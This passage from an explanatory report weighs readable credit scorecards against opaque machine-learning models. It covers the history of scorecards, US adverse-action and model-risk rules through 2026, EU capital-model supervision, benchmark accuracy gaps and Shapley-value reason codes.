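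How a lender builds the scorecard also affects the letter. For stability, the manual advises spreading the points over many characteristics instead of a few strong ones. Suppose a lender replaces one delinquency characteristic, on which an applicant would have lost 30 points, with three on which she loses 10 each. She also loses 20 points on file age, which now ranks above all three. Her missed payments still lower her score by 30 points in total, but the first reason in her letter is her short credit history.

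Opaque models have the same problem, because the main reason for a refusal can depend on which passing applicants the refused one is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records, trained a model made of many decision trees and looked at a refused applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her revolving credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her delinquency contributed most to the gap. When they used the same model and record but compared her with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who on average used only 27% of their credit, her use of revolving credit contributed most.

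A scorecard already divides the total score into points for each factor, so everyone who reads it finds the same division. A lender using an opaque model has to choose how to divide the score as well as which group to compare the applicant with. A scorecard therefore leaves lenders less choice over which reasons to give, but a regulator who wanted consistent letters would have to specify the comparison group even for lenders who use only scorecards.

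### Did the rule push lenders to scorecards?

Lenders were using scorecards well before Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, so that duty can't be why they first adopted them. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, traces the statistical idea to a 1941 report by David Durand for the National Bureau of Economic Research, but doubts that it had much influence on working lenders. Several retailers and mail-order firms developed scoring on their own. In the 1950s, the mail-order company Spiegel's reportedly had teams of women working out scores with punch cards and calculators.

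The commercial version came from Fair, Isaac & Company, the firm behind today's FICO score. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded it in California in 1956 to sell operations research, the use of mathematics to improve an organisation's decisions. They wrote to 50 large lenders offering to build scoring systems, and only American Investment, a finance company, replied. By 1958 it was using two of the firm's scorecards, and by 1960 Fair Isaac had developed a system for the lender's 800 offices.

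These scorecards were designed to suit the people who used them. Clerks in small towns worked out the score without calculators while the customer waited. They could add a column of numbers but would have struggled to multiply. Odds combine by multiplication, but their logarithms can be added, so points based on log-odds suited the clerks. Poon's evidence for this is partly company folklore, since she quotes an analyst who joined in the early 1980s and was repeating what older colleagues had told him. Still, the explanation fits the scorecard's format, a printed card with a table of points.

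Lenders also had commercial reasons to buy scorecards. A scorecard let them lend the same amount with fewer defaults, or lend more at the same default rate. Fair Isaac designed some cards so that a strong applicant could pass before the lender paid two or three dollars for a credit report. One analyst recalled that this saving sometimes covered the cost of developing a custom scorecard, which was around $32,000. Poon attributes the spread of scorecards across the industry largely to Fair Isaac's "perseverant commercial efforts".

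The law could still have sped up the adoption of scorecards after the mid-1970s. A lender without a scorecard would mostly have relied on loan officers, and it could learn their reasons only from notes or memory, whereas the reasons for a scored decision are in the points table. The duty to give reasons therefore probably made scoring somewhat more attractive than human judgement. This is much weaker evidence about how the duty affects a choice between a points table and an opaque model, which few lenders faced in 1976.

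Regulation B also favoured scoring more directly. It let a lender score an applicant's age only in a system that was "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that a system failing this test was still legal but counted as judgmental. Permission to score age could be valuable. In the manual's example, age has an information value (a measure of how well a single characteristic separates good accounts from bad) of 0.668, and the manual treats anything above 0.3 as strong. Other characteristics, such as the length of the credit history, would capture some of the same information.

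The test, though, required a lender to build the system with sound statistical techniques and either base it on its own data or check it against them. It didn't require a readable model, so in principle a neural network could pass. The most widely used scorecards didn't have to pass it. According to BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores*, credit bureaus could develop scores for many lenders to share because those scores leave out age, which exempts them from the test.

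Lenders also used scorecards where the notice rule didn't apply. From the late 1970s, Fair Isaac developed PreScore, a scorecard that banks used to decide whom to send credit card offers. The prospects hadn't applied for credit, so they weren't entitled to a letter of reasons. PreScore replaced lists of absolute requirements, which removed a prospect for failing any one of them. The lists were even easier to read than a points table, but they excluded too many good customers. Lenders gave up some readability for better predictions, and they still chose a scorecard. This isn't a clean test of the rule's influence, because Fair Isaac already had the software and experience to make scorecards and would naturally have used them again. But it is hard to argue that the notice rule made scorecards popular when lenders also wanted them for mailing lists.

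There is a stronger case that the rule helped keep scorecards in use. Both of the commentary's methods start from the applicant's points on each factor, which a scorecard has and an opaque model lacks. The drafters almost certainly had scorecards in mind, which were by then an established product. A lender with a points table could follow an official method using numbers it already had, while one with a neural network had to divide up its score by some other method and then defend the results as substantially similar to those of the official methods. A lender considering a more accurate model would have had to weigh that legal risk before switching.

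By the mid-2000s, people who built scorecards cited the notice rule as a reason for their choices. *Credit Risk Scorecards* lists the duty to give reasons among the considerations that may require a points format, along with ease of use and the lender's software, some of which could only run a model in that form. The manual treats the duty as a requirement of certain countries, notably the United States, but it teaches the same format to everyone, including lenders scoring existing customers for debt collection. Even where the law required no letter, having to change software and retrain staff would have discouraged lenders from switching to another format, so the notice rule was at most one of several reasons they kept using scorecards.

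## What did bank supervisors require of credit models?

The notice rule exists for applicants, while bank supervisors worry more about the bank itself, which can lose a great deal of money by trusting a bad model. Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is responsible for national banks, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their model risk guidance covered how banks should build, test and oversee models. Because supervisors expected a bank to understand and test any model it relied on, the guidance made opaque models more expensive to use, though it never banned them.

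The guidance applied to models that the notice rule doesn't cover, such as those for marketing and debt collection. But it applied only to banks, so a finance company or online lender without a bank charter could ignore the guidance unless it sold its models to banks. If Leike is right about competitive markets, competition from these lenders should have made any cost of following the guidance harder for banks to sustain.

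### From credit scoring to every model

In May 1997 the OCC issued Bulletin 1997-24, *Credit Scoring Models*, because its examiners had found some banks using scorecards on products and customers they weren't designed for, or overriding the scores too often. The OCC (1997) advised banks to evaluate new models carefully, whether they built or bought them, and to compare actual with expected performance periodically. It also warned that some models might include discriminatory characteristics. A bank can compare predicted and actual defaults without knowing how a model works, so the performance check was no harder for an opaque model than for a scorecard.

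In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued the guidance that shaped bank practice, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered models of every kind and addressed the harm, including financial loss, that follows from decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused" (OCC, 2011).

The guidance's central principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined in its covering letter as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence within the bank.

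Effective challenge takes much less work when reviewers can read the model. If a scorecard mistakenly rewards serious delinquency, as in the manual's example, a reviewer can see the mistake in the points table and object. In a model made of 500 decision trees, the same mistake would be scattered across thousands of branches, and the reviewer would have to suspect it and then run test cases to find it. A bank with such a model needs more specialised reviewers, and they need more time.

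The 2011 guidance divided validation, the formal checking of a model, into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Conceptual soundness means that the model's design makes sense. The agencies expected developers to justify their methods, assumptions and choice of variables, and to show that their judgement was consistent with published research and industry practice. For a scorecard with a dozen characteristics, an analyst can justify each one in a paragraph. The developer of a large tree ensemble can explain why the method generally works, but would struggle to explain why the model treats one combination of income, credit file age and recent inquiries differently from another.

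Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened, so it favours more accurate models. Loan results can take years to come in, and until then a bank has only tests on past borrowers and its judgement that the design is sound. A new model is therefore at a disadvantage if its design is hard to judge. If a model's predictions later go wrong, the bank has to find out why through monitoring. With a scorecard, analysts can compare each band's expected and actual defaults.

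Vendor models were the exception to the requirement that banks understand their models. Banks often buy credit scores from companies that keep their formulas secret. Under the 2011 guidance, banks still had to validate these products, but supervisors accepted that banks might have to rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly to see how the output changes. Supervisors therefore tolerated banks using scorecards that the vendor could read but the bank could not.

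The cost of meeting these demands could decide which model a bank chose. Suppose, hypothetically, that an opaque model would save a bank $400,000 a year in defaults on a $50 million loan book, but would cost $500,000 a year more to validate than a scorecard. The bank would keep the scorecard and give up the better predictions, thereby paying a legibility tax even though no supervisor told it which model to use. On a $500 million book, the same model would save $4 million and cost little more to validate than on the smaller book, so the bank would switch. The guidance therefore probably discouraged opaque models most in small portfolios. Supervisors softened this effect by accepting a simpler approach from banks whose models mattered less to their finances.

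### Explainability before 2026

The OCC's 2021 handbook, *Model Risk Management*, applied the 2011 principles to bank examinations and directed examiners to consider each bank's circumstances. In May 2022 Kevin Greenfield, the OCC's deputy comptroller for operational risk, described explainability to Congress as the extent to which a bank's staff understand and can explain the outcomes of their AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Supervisory Expectations For Artificial Intelligence Outlined By US OCC* (2022). If they can't, the bank might harm customers or break consumer law without noticing, and might be unable to apply model risk management.

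Greenfield wanted staff to understand the outcomes, and a post-hoc explanation might be enough for that even if they couldn't read the model. The CFPB's circular that month was stricter about opaque models, warning that lenders might be unable to check whether such explanations were accurate.

Although guidance isn't law, banks invested substantially in regular validation, documentation and separate review teams to follow it, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) by Orrick, a law firm that advises banks. Orrick adds that industry feedback and the OCC's own recent comments suggested the guidance was more rigid in practice than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks didn't need to validate their models every year.

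### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, issued by the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but leaves banks much more freedom in how to carry them out. The clearest effect on opaque models is in the passage on conceptual soundness:

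| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers assess | The quality of the design and construction, and the evidence for the methods and variables | The design, construction and testing during development, including key choices, assumptions and data |
| Theory | Developers should document support for the overall theory, along with every other model choice | Evaluating theory "may be important for some models" |
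| Where theory is impractical | No general alternative | "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical |
| Research and industry practice | Developers' judgement should be consistent with both | No mention |
| Comparison with other approaches | Part of the review, alongside theory | One of the possible alternatives to evaluating theory |
| Critical analysis | Review the developers' evidence and do further testing where necessary | Review the quality and extent of the developers' evidence |
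| Variables and sensitivity | Analyse how key assumptions and variables affect the output, and test small changes where appropriate | No mention in this passage |

The third row matters most for the legibility tax. A bank can now justify using a neural network by measuring how inputs affect the output, or by comparing the network with another model, without first giving a theory of why it works. The 2011 guidance made a similar allowance for vendors' secret formulas, and the agencies have in effect extended it to models that banks build themselves.

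The supervisors didn't define "interpretability measures" or set a standard for them. A bank could presumably use Shapley values, but the text gives no method for showing that they are right. Benchmarking a tree ensemble against a scorecard is reassuring if the two rank applicants in nearly the same order, but it doesn't explain the cases where they disagree, which are the reason for using the ensemble. Comparison with a good scorecard would at least give the bank the figures it needs to measure its own legibility tax.

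Like the 2011 text, the new one treats complexity as a source of risk. It states that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it makes. Oversight should then depend on the model's importance, judged by its purpose and the size of the business it affects. A tree ensemble that approves most of a large bank's credit cards would still need rigorous review.

The narrower definition of a model may help the simplest readable tools. The agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method, excluding simple arithmetic and rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A points table that loan officers drew up from experience would probably fall outside the guidance. A table derived from a logistic regression has statistical theory behind it, so to exclude it a bank would have to argue that it isn't complex.

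The agencies now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, though it may still be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. Banks between the two thresholds gained the most freedom. If the old guidance was keeping them on scorecards, they should now be adopting opaque models faster than before.

The new text states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This probably changed less than it appears to, because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 that stopped examiners from criticising banks simply for departing from guidance, and a footnote to the sentence cites those rules. The same footnote keeps the agencies' power to act against illegal conduct and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies could therefore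 still act against a bank that lost heavily on a model nobody understood, but not against one that merely skipped a recommended test.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinded the 1997 bulletin of specific advice on credit scorecards and the 2021 handbook for examiners, replacing both with the same general text.

### Generative AI and credit decisions

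The April guidance covers the kinds of opaque models lenders mostly consider, such as tree ensembles and neural networks trained to predict default. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The agencies said they excluded both because they were new and changing quickly, and that they would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. In May the OCC listed "lack of explainability" among the problems of governing advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

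The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the term federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order. The bulletin introduces a framework to help examiners assess banks' use of AI, mainly generative and agentic systems. It creates no new requirements for banks.

The main idea of the OCC's AI examiner framework is that controls should depend on the damage a system could do, however sophisticated it is. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) lists the OCC's examples for four tiers of risk. Real-time credit decisions are in the top tier, along with systems that make payments on their own. Underwriting in which AI helps a person assess the loan is in the second. Summarising documents for a credit memo is in the third, if a person reviews the summary.

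Explainability is one of several factors that can raise a system's tier in the OCC's framework. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the test as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as adverse-action notices. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC also acknowledges that opacity may make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or detect that it has broken a rule. An unexplainable model therefore gets closer scrutiny, as it did under the 2011 guidance, but the OCC doesn't rule it out.

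Generative systems may also answer the same question differently each time. If a language model refuses an applicant on one run and approves her on the next, the reason given for the refusal may reflect chance as much as her finances. According to the National Law Review, the OCC recognises that conventional validation may be insufficient for such systems and encourages banks to test how the systems respond to similar prompts. The OCC also warns against relying on a reviewer who only clicks to approve. Reviewers need the information and authority to reject an output, which is effective challenge applied to a single decision.

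Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the OCC ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The first objection is slightly overstated, since the framework's explainability factor refers to adverse-action notices. But explainability is only one factor in an illustrative ranking, and the published summaries describe no test of whether a stated reason is true.

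A week earlier, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. The first proposal would add fairly little to Regulation B, which already gives refused applicants a right to reasons. Audits could add more, because an outsider could check whether the reasons applicants receive match what the model did.

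Supervisors may find it difficult to act before something goes wrong. Under OCC and FDIC standards that took effect on 2 November, an examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding of a problem the bank must fix, only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. A possible future violation is not enough. If a bank can't verify the reasons its model generates but no examiner has found a false one, an examiner may be able to raise the concern but not issue the finding, unless the weakness also threatens the bank's finances.

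### European capital models

European supervisors have more power over the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Under EU law, a bank may use its own estimates of default for this calculation only if its supervisor approves the model first, and it also needs approval for material changes. The law requires the estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", which is a difficult standard to meet with a model nobody can understand.

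The European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU supervisors, considered machine learning in these models in a 2021 discussion paper and a 2023 follow-up report. It advised banks to avoid overly complex methods where simpler ones give similar results, and to make sure the people responsible for a model understand it. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects such models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

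Neither body bans opaque models, and the guide isn't law. But a bank that wants approval has to persuade its supervisor in advance, while a US bank can start using a credit model and defend it later if an examiner asks. EU law also requires the ratings a bank uses to calculate capital to play an essential part in approving loans, which makes it harder for the bank to show its supervisor a readable model while lending with an opaque one.

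The European Central Bank's condition that performance must justify complexity resembles Rudin's proposal that organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. A bank can hardly meet the ECB's condition without comparing the complex model with a simpler one. In the United States, that comparison is optional under SR 26-2.

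## How much accuracy does a readable credit model give up?

In tests on the same large sample of US loans, opaque models beat logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards, by between one and two AUC points (hundredths of AUC). More accurate readable models close part of that gap. Older academic comparisons are a poor guide to its size because most used very small samples.

### The early benchmarks

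The hybrid-scoring paper's figure of a 3 to 5 point gain for ensembles comes from *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015), which used eight loan datasets. In a draft of that paper, Lessmann and colleagues also reviewed 45 comparisons published since 2003. The average study used fewer than two datasets, and the median sample was 959 borrowers. Most relied on the same two public datasets, one Australian and one German, which could favour methods designed around them.

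Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues (2021) asked in *Deep learning for credit scoring* whether lenders should use neural networks with many layers. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, they concluded that such networks are more useful for unusual data such as text than for ordinary tables of facts about borrowers. Both benchmarks are now out of date as guides to the best opaque model, because a newer kind of neural network has outperformed the methods they tested.

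### Larger samples

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used records of 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. They fitted each model to 70% of the loans and tested it on the rest. In the simplest logistic regression, income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value each had a straight-line effect. A second version divided those three inputs into bands, as a scorecard does. The opaque model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

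The bands raised the AUC from 0.8522 to 0.8569. The random forest reached 0.8634, so banding closed about 42% of the gap without making the model harder to read.

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the non-profit FinRegLab, started from 750,266 Americans who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. It compared logistic regression with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. With the same credit bureau data for both models, XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.0178 at predicting default in the first 12 months.

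A third comparison, *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024), found a much larger accuracy gap between a widely used commercial credit score and a combination of XGBoost-style trees and a neural network, using a panel of a million US households.

| Study | Comparison model | Its AUC | Opaque model's AUC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuster and colleagues | Logistic regression, straight-line effects | 0.8522 | 0.8634 | 1.1 |
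| Fuster and colleagues | Logistic regression with bands | 0.8569 | 0.8634 | 0.7 |
| Zhao and Cochran | Logistic regression on bureau data | 0.8653 | 0.8831 | 1.8 |
| Albanesi and Vamossy | Commercial credit score | about 0.85 | about 0.91 | about 6 |

The six-point gap doesn't isolate the legibility tax, because Albanesi and Vamossy refitted their model every quarter and didn't know what data or period the score's developers had used. A lender could refit a scorecard more often too. Zhao and Cochran also tested a conventional credit score, which reached 0.8662, slightly better than their own logistic regression and 1.7 points behind XGBoost. The two studies defined default differently and may have used different scores, but the 1.7-point gap comes closer to isolating the effect of the model's form.

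Fuster and colleagues tested their models on loans from the same years they had used for fitting, and Zhao and Cochran held back certain months from a single year. Neither design would reveal an advantage that fades over time, as Hand found at the UK bank. Albanesi and Vamossy tested each model on borrowers two years later. The models' AUC stayed stable even through the 2007–2009 crisis, while the commercial score's fell. An opaque model's lead can therefore last, at least when the lender keeps refitting it.

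### Tabular foundation models

The strongest opaque models in 2026 are tabular foundation models, neural networks that their developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. A lender gives the network a table of past borrowers, marked as repaid or defaulted, along with the new applicants. The network then estimates each applicant's probability of default in one pass, without being trained on the lender's loans.

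*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* compares 33 methods on 14 datasets of between 1,000 and 532,428 loans. The best method, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best tree ensemble. The researchers tuned the tree ensembles for each dataset but used the foundation models without tuning.

Such a model is even harder to read than a tree ensemble. It has no formula specific to the lender, and the effect of a late payment on one applicant's score depends on the whole table of past borrowers.

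Logistic regression predicted the overall default rate more accurately. Averaged over the 14 datasets, its predicted rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate, whereas TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The underestimate matters little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but a lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates would charge too little. It could correct the error by adjusting the probabilities after the model has run.

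### Do small public datasets hide a larger gap?

The academic benchmarks may understate the gap because their datasets are small and already cleaned. A flexible model needs many examples to learn complicated patterns, and it may gain more from messy raw records than from a dozen tidy columns.

The point about sample size holds for tree ensembles. In an experiment that cut nine of the 14 datasets to 750 loans each, CatBoost scored 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. A benchmark of that size would suggest that a readable model gives up almost no accuracy. In Zhao and Cochran's much larger sample, XGBoost led logistic regression by 1.8 points.

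But the gap doesn't keep growing with sample size. Fuster and colleagues had about twelve times as many loans as Zhao and Cochran and found a smaller gap, perhaps because mortgages are different or because they used fewer inputs. Both gaps are smaller than the 3 to 5 points from the 2015 benchmark.

The point about cleaning is harder to settle. The mortgage study's inputs included the borrower's FICO score, which already summarises years of credit history, so the random forest had less left to find. Zhao and Cochran used far more detailed data, including individual bank transactions, but XGBoost's lead was about 2% whether the models used bureau data, the messier transaction data or both. However, their team had already turned the transactions into usable inputs, and a model working on the raw records might find more.

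All of these large US samples also include only people who obtained credit, while a lender has to judge everyone who applies. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so it isn't clear whether including them would widen or narrow the accuracy gap.

Foundation models may reverse the usual pattern in which lenders with few loans gain little accuracy from an opaque model. On 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, 2.7 points above logistic regression, because it uses patterns from its earlier training that a small lender's own data couldn't teach it. Its lead over CatBoost shrank from 2.3 points at 750 loans to 0.9 at 30,000.

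### Readable models that narrow the gap

Computer scientists have developed a readable model that removes the scorecard's main limitation, its inability to let one fact change the weight of another. It is called the additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M:

ln(odds of repaying) = a + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each *f* with one input is a curve or table showing how that characteristic changes the score. Each *f* with two inputs is a grid showing how much to add or subtract for each combination of the two. A scorecard is the version with no grids, in which every curve is a set of bands.

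For example, a lender might add this invented grid to its points table:

| | Credit file under 5 years | Credit file over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Using under 60% of available credit | 0 | 0 |
| Using over 60% of available credit | −10 | +12 |

Two applicants who both use 85% of their credit lose the same number of points in the main table, but the grid then moves their scores 22 points apart. A loan officer can still add up the total by hand.

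The explainable boosting machine, free software from Microsoft, is a common way to fit a GA2M. It makes a tiny correction to one characteristic's curve, then moves to the next, cycling through all of them thousands of times. The small steps keep the model from attributing a pattern that two characteristics share to only one of them. The software then adds the pairs of characteristics that most reduce the remaining errors. Twelve characteristics have 66 possible pairs, so the analyst has to limit the number of grids to keep the model readable.

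Grids complicate adverse-action notices. In the example above, the applicant loses 10 points for the combination of her card balances and her short credit file. The CFPB commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own points, so the lender must choose how to divide the loss or which factor to name.

Analysts can also convert some tree models into exactly equivalent scorecards. Suppose one tree adds 2 points if an applicant uses under 60% of her credit and subtracts 4 otherwise, and another adds 1 point if she uses under 80% and subtracts 5 otherwise. Together they give +3 below 60%, −3 between 60% and 80%, and −9 above 80%, which is a table with three bands. Five hundred trees with one split each still add up to one table per characteristic. If each tree can use two characteristics, the sum is a set of tables and grids. With deeper trees, the tables have too many dimensions for anyone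 to read.

A monotonic constraint is a weaker requirement than readability, and it can be applied to opaque models. It forces the score to move in only one direction as an input rises, if everything else stays the same. For example, the score might never fall as the time since the last missed payment gets longer. While building a tree, the software rejects any split that would break the rule. Jaywing (2019), a vendor of credit models, described intuitive responses to input data as critical in credit scoring, partly because rejected customers ask why. A constraint can reduce accuracy where the true pattern changes direction, as it does for people who use very little of their available credit. It can also improve accuracy by stopping the model from learning noise. A constrained tree ensemble is still opaque, since nobody can read off how many points an input is worth.

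The banded mortgage model closed two-fifths of the accuracy gap using bands alone. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* cites several studies in which new readable methods, including additive models, gave up little or no accuracy. But none of the 33 methods it tests is a GA2M, so even this benchmark, the broadest recent one, measures the gap between opaque models and ordinary logistic regression. The legibility tax should be smaller than that gap because it depends on the best readable model.

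### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, formerly Fair Isaac, released data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity lines of credit. It invited researchers to build an opaque model that predicted who would fall behind on payments, and then to explain how it worked.

Rudin's group at Duke University submitted a readable model instead. It sorted the 23 facts about each applicant into ten groups, such as delinquency and recent inquiries, and gave each group its own small scorecard. A final scorecard combined the ten results. An applicant could see which groups had counted against her and which facts within them mattered. Rudin reported that the group's readable models, neural networks and tree ensembles differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The entry didn't win the main prize, but FICO gave the team a separate award.

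The result is good evidence that a team can build an accurate readable model when it tries, but weaker evidence that the legibility tax is zero. A test on only 10,000 applicants can't reliably distinguish a one-point gap from no gap, and the larger US samples show gaps of one or two points. The data also included an outside estimate of each applicant's risk, which left less for a complex model to add. About half the applicants had gone bad, far more than in an ordinary loan book.

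### Model form and missing data

A lender can also lose accuracy because its data leave something out. FinRegLab's study separated this loss from the cost of a readable form by building models with and without cash-flow data, meaning the income, spending and balances in people's bank accounts:

| | Credit bureau data | Bureau and cash-flow data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8653 | 0.8682 |
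| XGBoost | 0.8831 | 0.8854 |

Changing the form of the model gained 1.8 points, while adding cash-flow data to the logistic regression gained 0.3. Making both changes gained 2.0 points, so the two improvements hardly overlap.

In this sample, then, requiring a readable model reduced accuracy more than leaving out bank data did. But the sample favours that result. Zhao and Cochran removed the few people without credit scores, and the rest had higher incomes and better scores than the population. The CFPB estimates that about 32 million US adults had no credit score in 2020. A bureau scorecard has little or no data on them, so bank data could matter much more. It could also matter much more for new businesses. *Cash Flow Underwriting with Bank Transaction Data* (2025) proposes scoring small Malaysian firms from their bank statements because lenders who rely on bureau data often turn them away.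 Its sample of 611 applicants is too small to measure a gap of a point or two.

Researchers disagree about whether a more flexible model can make up for thin data. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, measured by AUC. They attribute much of the problem to sparse credit records and doubt that a better algorithm could fix it. Albanesi and Vamossy, by contrast, found that their model improved predictions most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. Because they compared it with a commercial score, their results can't show how much of that improvement required an opaque model.

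A lender can put income and account balances into a points table as easily as into a neural network, so accuracy lost to missing data isn't part of the legibility tax. A lender that keeps a scorecard can recover some accuracy by buying better data, and applicants can still read the reasons for its decisions.

### What a gap of 1.8 points is worth

FinRegLab simulated a cautious lender that approves only people whose predicted chance of default is below 3%. With bureau data alone, logistic regression approved 65.18% of the sample and XGBoost approved 2.5 percentage points more. XGBoost also approved at least 9% fewer of the people who went on to default. The table below applies those results to a lender that receives 100,000 applications a year for $10,000 loans. It assumes that 1% of the loans approved by the logistic model default, that each default loses $6,000, and that each repaid loan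 earns $300 after other costs.

| | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loans | 65,180 | 67,680 |
| Defaults | 652 | 593 |
| Repaid loans | 64,528 | 67,087 |
| Earnings on repaid loans | $19.36 million | $20.13 million |
| Losses on defaults | $3.91 million | $3.56 million |
| Profit | $15.45 million | $16.57 million |

The opaque model adds about $1.1 million a year in profit, or 7%, on $652 million of lending. Roughly two-thirds of the gain comes from lending to more people who repay. If a banded or additive model closed 42% of the gap, as banding did in the mortgage data, and profit rose in proportion to AUC, the opaque model would earn about $650,000 a year more than the readable one.

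These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The simulation covers people who had already obtained credit, and a real pool of applicants would be riskier. At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders use, XGBoost approved only a few more people than logistic regression, and in some cases approved fewer, so most of its benefit came from avoiding defaults.

Borrowers don't share the gain evenly. In Fuster and colleagues' simulation of a competitive mortgage market, the random forest raised the acceptance rate from 77.7% to 79.3% for Black applicants and from 90.3% to 91.1% for white non-Hispanic applicants. It also raised the average interest rate for Black borrowers by about 0.04 percentage points and slightly lowered the average for white non-Hispanic borrowers.

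A more accurate model can also reduce the capital a bank must hold. *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default* (Alonso and Carbó, 2021), a Bank of Spain study, used data from one large Spanish bank and found that opaque models generally beat logistic regression, although the most complex ones weren't always the best. Alonso and Carbó estimated that replacing a form of logistic regression with XGBoost could cut the capital requirement by 12.4% to 17%. Required capital rises steeply with risk among the safest borrowers and then flattens, so a model that separates safe borrowers from risky ones more sharply lowers the total.

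If the lender in the example held $40 million of capital against its loans, that saving would free $5.0 million to $6.8 million. At a 10% annual cost of capital, this would be worth $500,000 to $680,000 a year. In Europe the lender would first need its supervisor's approval for the model.

The same gap in accuracy is worth much less to a small lender. With 2,000 applications a year instead of 100,000, the gain from XGBoost falls from $1.1 million to about $22,000. If the opaque model costs $500,000 a year more to build, validate and explain, the lender needs about 45,000 applications a year to break even, or 77,000 if a better readable model has already closed 42% of the gap. A vendor that sells one model to many lenders could spread the cost and lower that threshold.

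A small lender would also struggle to detect the gap. On 2,000 applications the logistic model would approve about 1,300 loans, of which 13 would default. An AUC calculated from so few defaults has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.065, more than three times the gap. Testing both models on the same borrowers would cancel some of that error, but probably not enough. XGBoost would reduce the 13 defaults to 12, but chance alone would typically change the number by three or four from year to year.

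## Can an explanation added afterwards replace a readable model?

A lender that replaces its scorecard with a tree ensemble still has to tell refused applicants why it refused them. If a post-hoc explanation can supply the reasons, the lender keeps the extra accuracy and avoids the legibility tax. Such explanations are probably adequate for the notice US law requires, provided the lender tests the tool that produces them. They are much less useful to an applicant who wants to know how to get approved, or whether the refusal was a mistake.

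### From a score to a reason code

The lender first has to find the inputs that raised the applicant's predicted risk, then translate them into reason codes, the standard phrases that appear in notices. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for the first step, developed in the model-risk department of Wells Fargo, a large US bank.

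The lender picks a reference applicant whom it would approve. It takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two people and divides that difference among the factors. With a scorecard this is subtraction. In an opaque model, one factor can change the effect of another, so the answer depends on the order in which the lender swaps the reference applicant's values for the refused applicant's. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players, average over every possible order:

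Share of factor k = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! ÷ K! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

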